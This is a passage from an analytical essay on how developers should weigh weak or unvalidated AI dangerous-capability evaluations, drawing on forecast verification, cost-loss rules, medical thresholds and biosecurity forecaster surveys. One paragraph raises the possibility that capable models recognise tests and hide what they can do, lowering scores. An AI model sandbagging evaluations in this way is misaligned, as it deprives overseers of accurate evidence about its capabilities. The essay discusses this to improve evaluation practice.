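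Doctors have misread results like this. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials found a statistically significant effect. Taken together, all 24 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the nonsignificant results had long delayed recognition of how well streptokinase worked. In another case, researchers compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

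Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They are less comfortable with using missing evidence as a reason to do nothing about a possible threat to public health. In both situations, we should ask which effects are still compatible with the data. After the Active Site trial, for example, a doubling of novices' success was still quite possible, but a fivefold increase was very unlikely.

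### Value before proof

Jarman and Smith (2012) argue in *Distinguishing between skill and value in hurricane forecasting* that a forecast can be worth using long before anyone can show that it has skill. Hurricane forecasters who make one prediction a year may need decades to build a convincing record. Jarman and Smith think that people who infer that improved forecasts are of little use until then are confusing skill with value.

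They illustrate the mistake with a story in which a statistician forecasts each year's destructive storms and an underwriter bets on the forecasts. The underwriter promises to pay royalties as soon as the statistician can prove that the forecasts have skill, but she may have made a fortune by then.

To see how long this might take, Jarman and Smith simulated a hurricane record in which the average number of storms rose and fell over a 24-year cycle. They gave 2,048 simulated forecasters an imperfect model that had the length of the cycle right but the shape of the probabilities wrong. The forecasters then played a version of a betting game that *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette* (Hagedorn and Smith, 2008) recommends for explaining skill to non-specialists. Each year, a forecaster spreads all of their money over the possible numbers of storms in proportion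 to the model's probabilities. The house sets its odds from the long-run frequencies. A forecaster gains money whenever they gave the actual number of storms a higher probability than the house did.

About 99% of the forecasters had made a worthwhile profit by year 40, but it took 128 years for the same share to show statistically significant skill. About half could show it after 16 years and 72% after 32, but waiting for proof would still have cost nearly all of them money.

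Every forecaster in the simulation had a model with real skill, so the simulation shows how much is lost by waiting if the forecast is good, but not how likely an unproven forecast is to be good. The forecasters also bet every year, so one with a bad model would have noticed the losses, whereas a developer who acts on an evaluation may never find out whether the warning was right. We therefore need a way to allow for the possibility that the test doesn't work at all.

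### What an unvalidated test is worth

Suppose that a test works with probability q. If it works, its hit rate is H and its false alarm rate is F. If it doesn't work, it is pure noise and gives a warning with probability r, whether or not the model is dangerous. For somebody who does not know which is the case, the rates are

hit rate = qH + (1 − q)r,

false alarm rate = qF + (1 − q)r.

Noise adds the same amount to the warning rates for dangerous and harmless models, so the difference between the two rates is q(H − F), where q is the probability that the test works, and H and F are the rates at which a working test gives warnings for dangerous and harmless models. This difference is above zero whenever q is above zero and H is greater than F. A warning must then raise the probability of danger, if only slightly.

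If H = 0.8, F = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a test known to work has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If there is only a 30% chance that it works (q = 0.3), the hit rate is 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59 and the false alarm rate is 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41, so the ratio falls to about 1.44. The table shows how much a warning raises a 10% probability of danger for other values of q.

| Chance that the test works (q) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a warning |
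|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% | 1.13 | 11% |
| 30% | 59% | 41% | 1.44 | 14% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 1.86 | 17% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |

So the lack of validation removes most of the test's value as evidence, but not all of it. An all-clear also becomes weaker evidence. With q at 30%, an all-clear lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 7%, whereas one from a test known to work would lower it to under 3%. A developer who dismisses a warning because the test is unvalidated should be just as reluctant to rely on its all-clears.

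This is close to Peirce's mixture of an infallible forecaster and a random one. Peirce worked out the share of each from a record of results, but there is no such record here, so q is a judgement about whether the test measures the right thing.

A warning is also worth more if a broken test would rarely give one. With q still at 30%, the ratio is 2.9 if a broken test would give a warning 5% of the time, but only 1.25 if it would give one 95% of the time.

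H and F, like q, are guesses. The calculation also assumes that noise produces warnings equally often for dangerous and harmless models, and that whether the test works does not depend on whether this particular model is dangerous. It applies only to a single result. Ten question sets that all leave out laboratory work share a flaw, and if their scores rise and fall together, ten warnings provide little more evidence than one.

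The most important assumption is that more capable models don't tend to score lower on the test. They could if they were better at recognising a test and hiding what they can do, or if they refused more of the questions. Anthropic ran several biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without the usual safety training, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

Suppose the test has a probability w of being reversed, with its hit and false alarm rates swapped. The difference between the overall rates becomes (q − w)(H − F), so a warning still raises the probability of danger as long as the test is more likely to work than to be reversed. With q = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 1.27. If q and w are equal, the ratio is exactly 1, and if w is larger, a warning should be mildly reassuring. A critic who calls the test worthless because it might be reversed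 therefore needs some reason to think reversal is at least as likely as the test working.

### When a weak forecast does harm

A forecast that contains some information can still lead to bad decisions if people believe its stated probability. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, give the example of a farmer who plants a certain crop when the forecast probability of a wet season is above 80%. If a wet season arrives after only half of those forecasts, the farmer may lose everything the crop was supposed to gain.

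Such a mistake can lose money quickly in the betting game. Suppose wet seasons occur half of the time and the forecaster always says 80%. The forecaster's money grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in a wet season and shrinks by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in a dry one. After one wet season and one dry season, 64% of the stake is left, which is equivalent to losing 20% per round. A forecaster who always said 50% would lose nothing.

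The farmer's forecast lacks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Weisheimer and Palmer checked the calibration of a leading European forecasting system, using its retrospective forecasts for 1981 to 2010. For each region, they plotted how often an event happened against the probability the system had given it, and fitted a line. If the slope is 1, users can take the probabilities literally, and if it is zero, the event happened no more often when the system gave it a higher probability.

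The slope was negative for dry summers in northern Europe, so dry summers were less common when the system gave them a higher probability. Weisheimer and Palmer call such forecasts "dangerously useless". For southern Europe, they could not distinguish the slope from zero and labelled the forecasts "not useful". That label covers both forecasts with no skill and forecasts with too short a record to show any. The label is sensible advice for a farmer who would take the probabilities literally, but less sensible for someone prepared to correct them.

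The correction is to pull the forecast towards the base rate, which statisticians call shrinkage. When the fitted line passes through the base rate, as it did in this study, the corrected probability is

base rate + slope × (stated probability − base rate).

With a base rate of 33%, a stated probability of 80% and a slope of 0.5, the corrected probability is about 57%. With a slope of zero, it equals the base rate. Weisheimer and Palmer warn that thirty years of data is too little to make such corrections dependable.

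AI evaluations don't have even that much data, but allowing for the chance that a test is broken has the same effect. In the example above, someone who was sure the test worked would put the danger at 31% after a warning. Someone who gave the test a 30% chance of working would say 14%, much closer to the base rate of 10%. The estimate drops this much because the warning is also evidence that the test is broken. A broken test, which produces only noise, gives a warning half of the time, while a working test gives one only 26% of the time, so a warning lowers the chance that the test works from 30% to 18%.

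Evaluators seldom state their results as probabilities, but people can still read too much into them. Someone who hears that a model beats expert virologists on a written test can easily conclude that it can guide a novice through the actual work. Shrinkage makes that mistake less likely while still giving the result some weight.

### When every model passes

A test can also lose its skill. If every new model passes, dangerous or harmless, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the Peirce score is 0. The questions may be as good as before, but they no longer separate the models that developers need to tell apart. A pass then doesn't change the probability of danger, which may already be quite high based on other evidence.

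*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks. The paper calls a benchmark that cannot reliably distinguish the best models saturated if their scores are near the ceiling, and stagnated if there is still room to improve. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private did little to prevent saturation, but having experts select them helped.

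The Virology Capabilities Test shows why the pass mark matters. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 0.221. Claude Opus 5 (0.55), Mythos 5.1 (0.58) and Mythos 5 (0.59) all passed easily. The scores don't rank the models reliably either, because an older version of the test put Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5. But the models are still far from full marks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the leading ones at around 52%. The pass mark is no longer informative, though the test may become informative again when a much stronger model arrives.

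Developers can respond by dropping a test or by using finer measures. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It kept the task in a test of designing RNA sequences but added measures, such as how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences. These separate recent models better than the original scores did.

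Evaluators may also be able to learn more from old questions. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere looked only at questions that models had answered correctly. They had an AI judge compare how pairs of models reached their answers, and used the comparisons to predict performance on harder questions. The error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average of its predecessors. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. The method also relies heavily on seeing that reasoning, which companies do not always share. It restores only the ability to tell models apart on written or computer tasks.

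### Checking a test without waiting for a disaster

As long as no AI-assisted catastrophe has happened, we can't calculate the hit rate of a test meant to predict one. The false alarm rate is hardly easier to measure. If a developer gets a warning, adds a filter and sees no attack, the warning may have been false, nobody may have tried, or the filter may have stopped an attempt.

Tests can be checked against nearer outcomes, but the results are sometimes discouraging. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that language models' refusals were a poor guide to the estimated functional risk of the protein sequences the models produced. Anthropic has similar doubts about a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade DNA suppliers' screening. The test's automatic grading may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject approaches that would, so the company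 plans to stop using the test.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past human trials to train a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers could then estimate the uplift from each new AI model cheaply, and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a set limit. The approach would also give benchmark designers a reason to look for questions that predict what people can actually do.

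The obstacle is the small number of trials. Participants at Active Site could use models from three companies, so the eight-week study supplies roughly one data point for such a prediction. A formula fitted to older models might also fail on a new kind of model, as the AI judges did with reasoning models. With enough trials, a developer could replace the guessed value of q with measured hit and false alarm rates for predicting laboratory success.

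## When does a weak signal justify a cheap precaution?

A warning from a test that probably doesn't work might raise the probability of danger from 10% to 14%. Whether 14% justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Meteorologists have had a simple rule for such decisions since the 1920s, and it often favours a cheap precaution at probabilities far below 14%.

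### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives the rule for someone who will lose an amount L if bad weather comes, but can prevent the loss by paying C beforehand. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while protection always costs C. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L.

Few precautions work perfectly. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, divide the loss into a part that the user can prevent and a part that will happen anyway. If e is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, then

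expected cost of doing nothing = pL,

expected cost of acting = C + (1 − e)pL.

Acting costs less when C is smaller than epL, so the rule becomes

act if p > C/(eL).

A precaution is worth its cost when the probability of harm exceeds the action threshold, C/(eL), where C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss the harm would cause, and e is the fraction of that harm the precaution prevents. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the harm would cost $1 billion. If the filter always works, the threshold is 0.1%. If it prevents only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because attackers can switch to another AI model, the threshold rises to 0.5%.

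Low thresholds are common in ordinary life. Richardson lists studies that put C/L at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads. People who especially fear a large loss should act at even lower probabilities.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) allows the loss to include non-financial harms such as human suffering, if the user is willing to measure them on the same scale as the cost of acting. It also points out that the rule works without a forecast. Someone who knows only the base rate should always take a precaution if its cost is low enough relative to the loss, and otherwise never take it.

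### The snow that didn't come

Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes an institution in central Pennsylvania that had to prepare for 3 to 5 inches of overnight snow in December 2008. If snow blocked the roads and parking areas, the institution would have to close, which would cost more than $1 million. Overtime for crews to clear the snow would cost $3,000 to $4,000. At the higher overtime figure, the action threshold was 4,000/1,000,000, or 0.4%.

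About one inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. But the forecasts had implied roughly a 40% chance of more than 3 inches if everything fell as snow. Even if the real chance was only 10%, the institution was paying $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Grumm, who works for the US National Weather Service, concludes that the forecast was good for this user.

The weather service expects about 80% of its short-term warnings to come true, which is sensible for public announcements because people stop listening after too many false alarms. But an institution that waited for an 80% probability would be waiting for 200 times the probability at which it should act.

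With a threshold of 0.4%, the crews should stand by on every night when the chance of heavy snow is more than 1 in 250. A Pennsylvania winter may have many such nights, including some when no forecaster has mentioned heavy snow. The institution can justify calling the crews in on those nights without a forecast of heavy snow, and only a very reliable forecast against it would justify sending them home.

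### When a test result can change the decision

The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. Take the unvalidated test from the previous section, which had a 30% chance of working, and so a hit rate of 0.59 and a false alarm rate of 0.41. Suppose that the base rate of danger is 1%. Then

probability after a warning = (0.59 × 0.01) / (0.59 × 0.01 + 0.41 × 0.99) ≈ 1.43%,

probability after an all-clear = (0.41 × 0.01) / (0.41 × 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.99) ≈ 0.70%.

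The result can change the decision only if the action threshold lies between 0.70% and 1.43%. With a lower threshold, the precaution is worth taking even after an all-clear, and with a higher one, it isn't worth taking even after a warning.

The table applies this to three precautions, each of which would completely prevent a $100 million loss. The last three columns give the average total cost of the precaution and any loss that still happens.

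| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | Never act | Always act | Act only after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.2% | $1 million | **$200,000** | $490,000 |
| $1 million | 1% | $1 million | $1 million | **$820,000** |
| $5 million | 5% | **$1 million** | $5 million | $2.5 million |

A developer who takes the $200,000 precaution only after a warning does much worse than one who always takes it, because the test misses 41% of dangerous models. Taking the $5 million precaution after every warning is expensive because nearly all warnings are false. The test is worth using only for the $1 million precaution.

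If the filter's threshold was below 0.70%, the 1% base rate and the size of the loss were reason enough to add it. The developer should have done so before running the test, and shouldn't remove the filter after an all-clear. Critics of cheap precautions often overlook this when they show that an evaluation is poor and conclude that the developer had no reason to add a filter. Similarly, a developer can't use a weak warning to defend an expensive measure that the base rate doesn't come close to justifying.

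A better test can change more decisions. If the developer knew that this test worked, its rates would be 0.80 and 0.20, and it could change the decision for any threshold between 0.25% and 3.9%. If the test were pure noise, the probability would be 1% after either result, so the result could never change the decision.

Many evaluations produce a score, which contains more information than a warning or an all-clear. Even a middling score is a reason to take a very cheap precaution, but a halt should require an extremely high one. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual calculation, which reduces a graded medical test to positive or negative, makes testing look worthwhile less often than it is. The figures of 0.70% and 1.43% therefore understate how often a graded evaluation could matter.

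### How much a weak test can save

Richardson measures a forecast's value by comparing what it saves with what a perfect forecast would save:

value = (cost without the forecast − cost with it) / (cost without it − cost with a perfect forecast).

For the $1 million precaution, the average cost is $1 million without the test and about $822,000 with it, a saving of $178,000. With a perfect test, the developer would pay for the precaution only in the 1% of cases that needed it, so the average cost over all cases would be $10,000, a saving of $990,000. The value is therefore 178,000/990,000, or 0.18.

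That is also the test's Peirce score, 0.59 − 0.41. Richardson shows that a forecast's value, as a fraction of a perfect forecast's value, is highest for a user whose action threshold equals the base rate, and that for this user it equals the Peirce score. This user does equally well by always acting or never acting, so information helps most. The value falls as the threshold moves away from the base rate, reaching zero at 0.70% and 1.43%.

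Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain or snow from a single run of a leading European weather model. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 gained up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing.

Finley's tornado forecasts look much better by this measure than by their accuracy, which was lower than if he had forecast "no tornado" every time. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his all-clears, so anyone with an action threshold between those figures could have gained from his forecasts. Suppose somebody could spend $5 after each forecast to prevent a $100 loss if a tornado came. Over Finley's 2,803 forecasts, they would have lost $5,100 by never protecting themselves, the same as if they had followed constant forecasts of "no tornado". Always protecting themselves would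 have cost $14,015, and following Finley would have cost $2,800 in protection and damage.

Which forecast is best therefore depends on who will use it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to forecasts of severe influenza seasons. It found no clear relationship between a model's value to decision-makers and its original ranking, which used a standard accuracy score.

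### Can free evidence make a decision worse?

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931.

The proof is short. Suppose that someone would choose action A without the evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, they can still choose A, and they will switch only if another action now has a higher expected utility. Their choice is therefore at least as good as A for every possible result, and so it is at least as good on average. In symbols, where r is a result and a is an action,

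Σ P(r) × max EU(a given r) ≥ max Σ P(r) × EU(a given r).

On the left, the person chooses the best action after seeing each result. On the right, they choose one action in advance. The two sides are equal if no result would change the choice, as with the $200,000 and $5 million precautions.

The proof assumes that the developer is free to ignore the evidence. In the table, a developer who had promised to take the $5 million precaution after any warning would spend an average of $2.5 million, compared with $1 million for a developer who never ran the test. Some cautious decision-makers can't settle on a single probability and judge each option by its worst plausible average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information can likewise hurt them only if they must act on it.

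An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a test result. If the safeguard is expensive, the developer has a reason to avoid running weak tests, or to set the threshold for a warning so high that the tests never trigger one. But a commitment also helps to stop the developer from talking itself out of inconvenient warnings. The developer can avoid this conflict for cheap safeguards by adopting them before testing, and reserve commitments for expensive measures and better tests.

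Good's theorem has other conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that information can reduce welfare when other people respond to someone acquiring it, and that the theorem can fail when a person's actions change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about. For example, a developer that publishes an evaluation showing exactly which dangerous tasks a model does well may attract the people it was worried about, though a confidential test carries less of this risk.

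### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they know whether the patient is ill. Pauker and Kassirer developed a rule for this in the 1970s. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit),

where the harm is what a healthy patient suffers from unnecessary treatment and the benefit is what a sick patient gains. This is the cost-loss rule in another form. A needless precaution does harm C, and a needed one brings a net benefit of eL − C, so the formula gives C/(eL).

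*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, adds the choice of testing first. If the disease is improbable enough, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the probability below the treatment threshold. If it is probable enough, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between these two levels, and even there a test that is risky for the patient may not be worthwhile.

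Doctors' intuitive thresholds for treatment can be much higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on tuberculosis, which is often fatal without treatment and hard to confirm. The calculated thresholds were around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, but most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. In one study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the typical intuitive threshold was 25%, while the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2% to 3%.

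One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. They may also be allowing for crowded clinics and scarce drugs, which the formula leaves out, so part of the gap may be reasonable. Still, the doctors applied a standard roughly ten times as strict as their own estimates implied. A developer who wants convincing evidence before adding a cheap filter may also be applying a stricter standard than their own estimates imply.

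### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

To apply the rule to biology, we need an estimate of how much an evaluation result should change the probability of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for such estimates in a survey about the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

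They first predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median, or middle, forecast.

| | Internet only | With AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result of the trial** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

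The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or deliberately, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so this is weak evidence that the estimates had become more accurate.

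The trial surprised most of the forecasters, but they changed their view of the outbreak risk only slightly. That is reasonable, because much of the risk comes from sources other than novices using AI, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if AI still made no large difference, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. These results would therefore only about double or quadruple the typical forecaster's estimate. Any precaution worth taking at a 0.3% risk would still be worth taking, but the increase would not justify one with a threshold of 5%.

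The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. But they made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025.

### What a safeguard might be worth

The 0.7% covers every major outbreak that people might cause, with or without AI. A developer's safeguard can remove only some of the risk that AI adds. In the illustrative calculation that follows, only the first two figures come from the survey.

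- **Risk that AI adds.** A fivefold uplift raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is 0.4 percentage points.
- **Loss.** An outbreak costs $1 trillion, the lowest amount of damage that counted as major.
- **Probability of the uplift.** There is a 10% chance that current models would help novices this much. (Invented.)
- **Share removed.** One developer's safeguard removes 10% of the added risk, because some attackers would get past it or use another company's model. (Invented.)

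The safeguard is then worth

10% × 0.4% × 10% × $1 trillion = $40 million a year.

If we had multiplied the whole 0.7% by $1 trillion, we would have got $7 billion, which is 175 times too much.

In the rule, the uncertain event is that the models give a fivefold uplift. If they do, the added outbreak risk costs an average of $4 billion a year, which is L. The safeguard prevents a tenth of that, so eL is $400 million. If the chance of such an uplift is 10%, a safeguard costing $5 million a year is clearly worth having, since its threshold is 5/400, or 1.25%. At the same 10% chance, a measure that removes the same share of the risk but costs $100 million a year isn't worth having, because its threshold is 25%.

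Suppose the developer runs the same unvalidated test as before. A warning raises the probability of the uplift from 10% to 13.8%, and raises the safeguard's value to $55 million. An all-clear lowers the probability to 7.2% and the value to $29 million. The result therefore matters only for safeguards that cost between $29 million and $55 million a year. The developer should adopt cheaper ones without waiting for the test.

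These figures include everyone's losses, but the developer pays for the safeguard and other people would suffer nearly all of the harm. A company that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller L and reject safeguards that are good value for the public.

### Does the rule work for somebody who decides only a few times?

The cost-loss rule minimises average costs over many decisions, but a decision-maker may not make many. Livezey and Mayes (2004), in *Value of climate forecasts with marginal to modest skill to real users*, raise this objection for seasonal forecasts. Someone who uses a winter forecast can decide only once a year, so to be reasonably sure of gaining from forecasts with little skill, they would have to follow them consistently for decades while their business stayed much the same. Livezey and Mayes also considered users who give up after two wrong forecasts in a row.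 They doubted that an individual user would benefit from forecasts with so little skill.

The snow-clearing institution would have this problem too. Suppose it calls in crews on 20 nights, each with a 1% chance of heavy snow. It spends $80,000 and avoids an expected loss of $200,000, so the policy is worthwhile. But there is an 82% chance that no heavy snow falls on any of those nights, in which case the manager who approved the overtime cannot point to any loss it prevented.

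This is a better reason to expect people to abandon sensible precautions than to think the precautions are mistaken. Someone who makes only one decision still has to choose between a small certain loss and the risk of a large one, and the large loss is no easier to bear for happening in a one-time decision. If anything, they should be more willing to accept the small loss, because they won't have many other decisions over which to recover from a disaster.

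A calculation in Stephenson's *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (2025) supports this. It assumes that a hazard occurs on one in 30 occasions and that protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants to minimize the average cost of 30 decisions should choose a warning system with a false alarm rate of about 8%, while a user who wants to minimize the worst totals should accept a rate of about 23%. Users who mainly fear a catastrophe should therefore tolerate many more false alarms.

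Livezey and Mayes accept that it makes sense to issue seasonal forecasts with modest skill if enough people use each one, because the gains and losses then average out across users. Society is in a similar position with AI, since many developers make decisions based on weak evidence about many models. But the averaging is less complete than it is for forecast users, because one pandemic could outweigh the savings from every precaution the developers skipped.

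### Does a vast loss justify anything?

As L grows, C/(eL) approaches zero, so the rule seems to justify precautions against almost any imaginable danger. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for someone's wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

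There is no agreed solution. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the view that a tiny probability of something good enough can be better than a certain modest benefit. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines two ways to avoid this conclusion: putting an upper limit on how much an outcome can matter, and ignoring very small probabilities. It shows that an upper limit, combined with the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of its parts, can imply that we should choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

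The biology case doesn't depend on the answer. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people sometimes misuse the term for any argument with high stakes, though the puzzle also requires a very small probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the same site, argues that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and that risks at least that probable shouldn't raise the worry about Pascal's mugging. In the illustration, the safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a major outbreak by 1 in 25,000, which is 40 times one in a million.

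A weak test is also of little use against a really tiny probability. Stephenson shows that acting on warnings beats never acting only if the likelihood ratio is greater than

(threshold odds) / (base-rate odds).

If the base rate is one in a million and the threshold is 0.1%, the likelihood ratio must be more than about 1,000 to justify the precaution. The unvalidated test in the previous section had a ratio of 1.44. A weak signal of a very unlikely danger therefore doesn't justify even a fairly cheap precaution.

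The objection becomes serious again if we replace the trillion-dollar loss with human extinction and treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss. The threshold then falls so low that the rule justifies very expensive measures. But precautions can also have a small chance of doing great harm. For example, a filter might delay research that would have stopped a natural pandemic. Anyone who counts a precaution's remote benefits must also count its remote harms, and the answer then depends on which are more probable.

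The rule also applies to only one precaution at a time. A developer that spent $1 million guarding against each of a thousand far-fetched dangers might pass the test every time, yet it would spend $1 billion in total. With a limited budget, it should rank precautions by how much harm each prevents per dollar and fund the highest-ranked first.

### What if the inputs are guesses?

Two of the four inputs in the illustration were invented, and the two from the survey also rest on judgement. An earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives some reason to distrust such judgements. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities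 Test. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already did. Yet the median in the later survey, which covered the trial of o3 and other models, was still 0.3%. The respondents and exact questions differed, but one explanation is that experts overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds.

In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of the models and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI added. That 90% assumes both safeguards apply across all developers, so the 10% in the illustration is not obviously too low for one company acting alone.

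Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk by multiplying the number of people who could make a virus by the chance that they would try, avoid being caught and start an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. His range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Five superforecasters and six experts who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

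The next table shows how the safeguard's value changes with the inputs. The last row replaces the illustration's $4 billion a year with Righetti's $100 billion, which is larger mainly because the epidemics in his estimate kill far more people.

| Change to the illustration | Worth of the safeguard per year |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| 1% chance of the uplift, instead of 10% | $4 million |
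| Safeguard removes 1% of the added risk, instead of 10% | $4 million |
| Both of these changes | $400,000 |
| Righetti's estimate of the added loss | $1 billion |

With a range this wide, people can choose inputs that produce the answer they want. But a developer that rejects a $5 million safeguard without doing the calculation is still acting as if the benefit were worth less than $5 million. Writing down the inputs at least lets other people see where they disagree, and Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change the assumptions.

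A developer can also start with the cost of a precaution, which is usually much easier to estimate than the probability of a disaster. Gerlee and colleagues accept that nobody can find the exact cost-loss ratio for a severe influenza season, but they think health officials could estimate its parts, such as the costs of vaccine campaigns and hospital stays. Once the developer has worked out the threshold, it may be obvious whether the probability is plausibly above it, even when nobody knows the exact probability.

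Whether such guesses are enough to decide on a safeguard depends on its price. If keeping logs cost $100,000 a year and removed as much risk as the safeguard in the table, it would be worth doing in all five rows. A $5 million filter would be worth it in only two, so the developer would have to decide which inputs to believe.

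## What if nobody can put a number on the risk?

Advisers may give a developer very different probabilities for the same disaster. In the survey about the Active Site trial, the highest quarter of estimates of the yearly outbreak risk were at least 200 times as high as the lowest quarter. Reporting only the median hides this disagreement. Decision theorists have developed rules for choosing without a single probability, and governments have the precautionary principle, though they word it in several incompatible ways.

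### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Suppose that a new AI model may have a dangerous capability. If it does, someone will use it to attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Advisers put the probability that the model has the capability anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, and nobody can show that any figure in that range is wrong. The developer is considering two precautions. A filter costs $500,000 and has a 50% chance of stopping the attack. A long delay costs $20 million and would certainly prevent it. These figures are invented. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, including damage.

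| | If the probability is 0.2% | If the probability is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2 million | $50 million |
| Add the filter | $1.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Delay the release | $20 million | $20 million |

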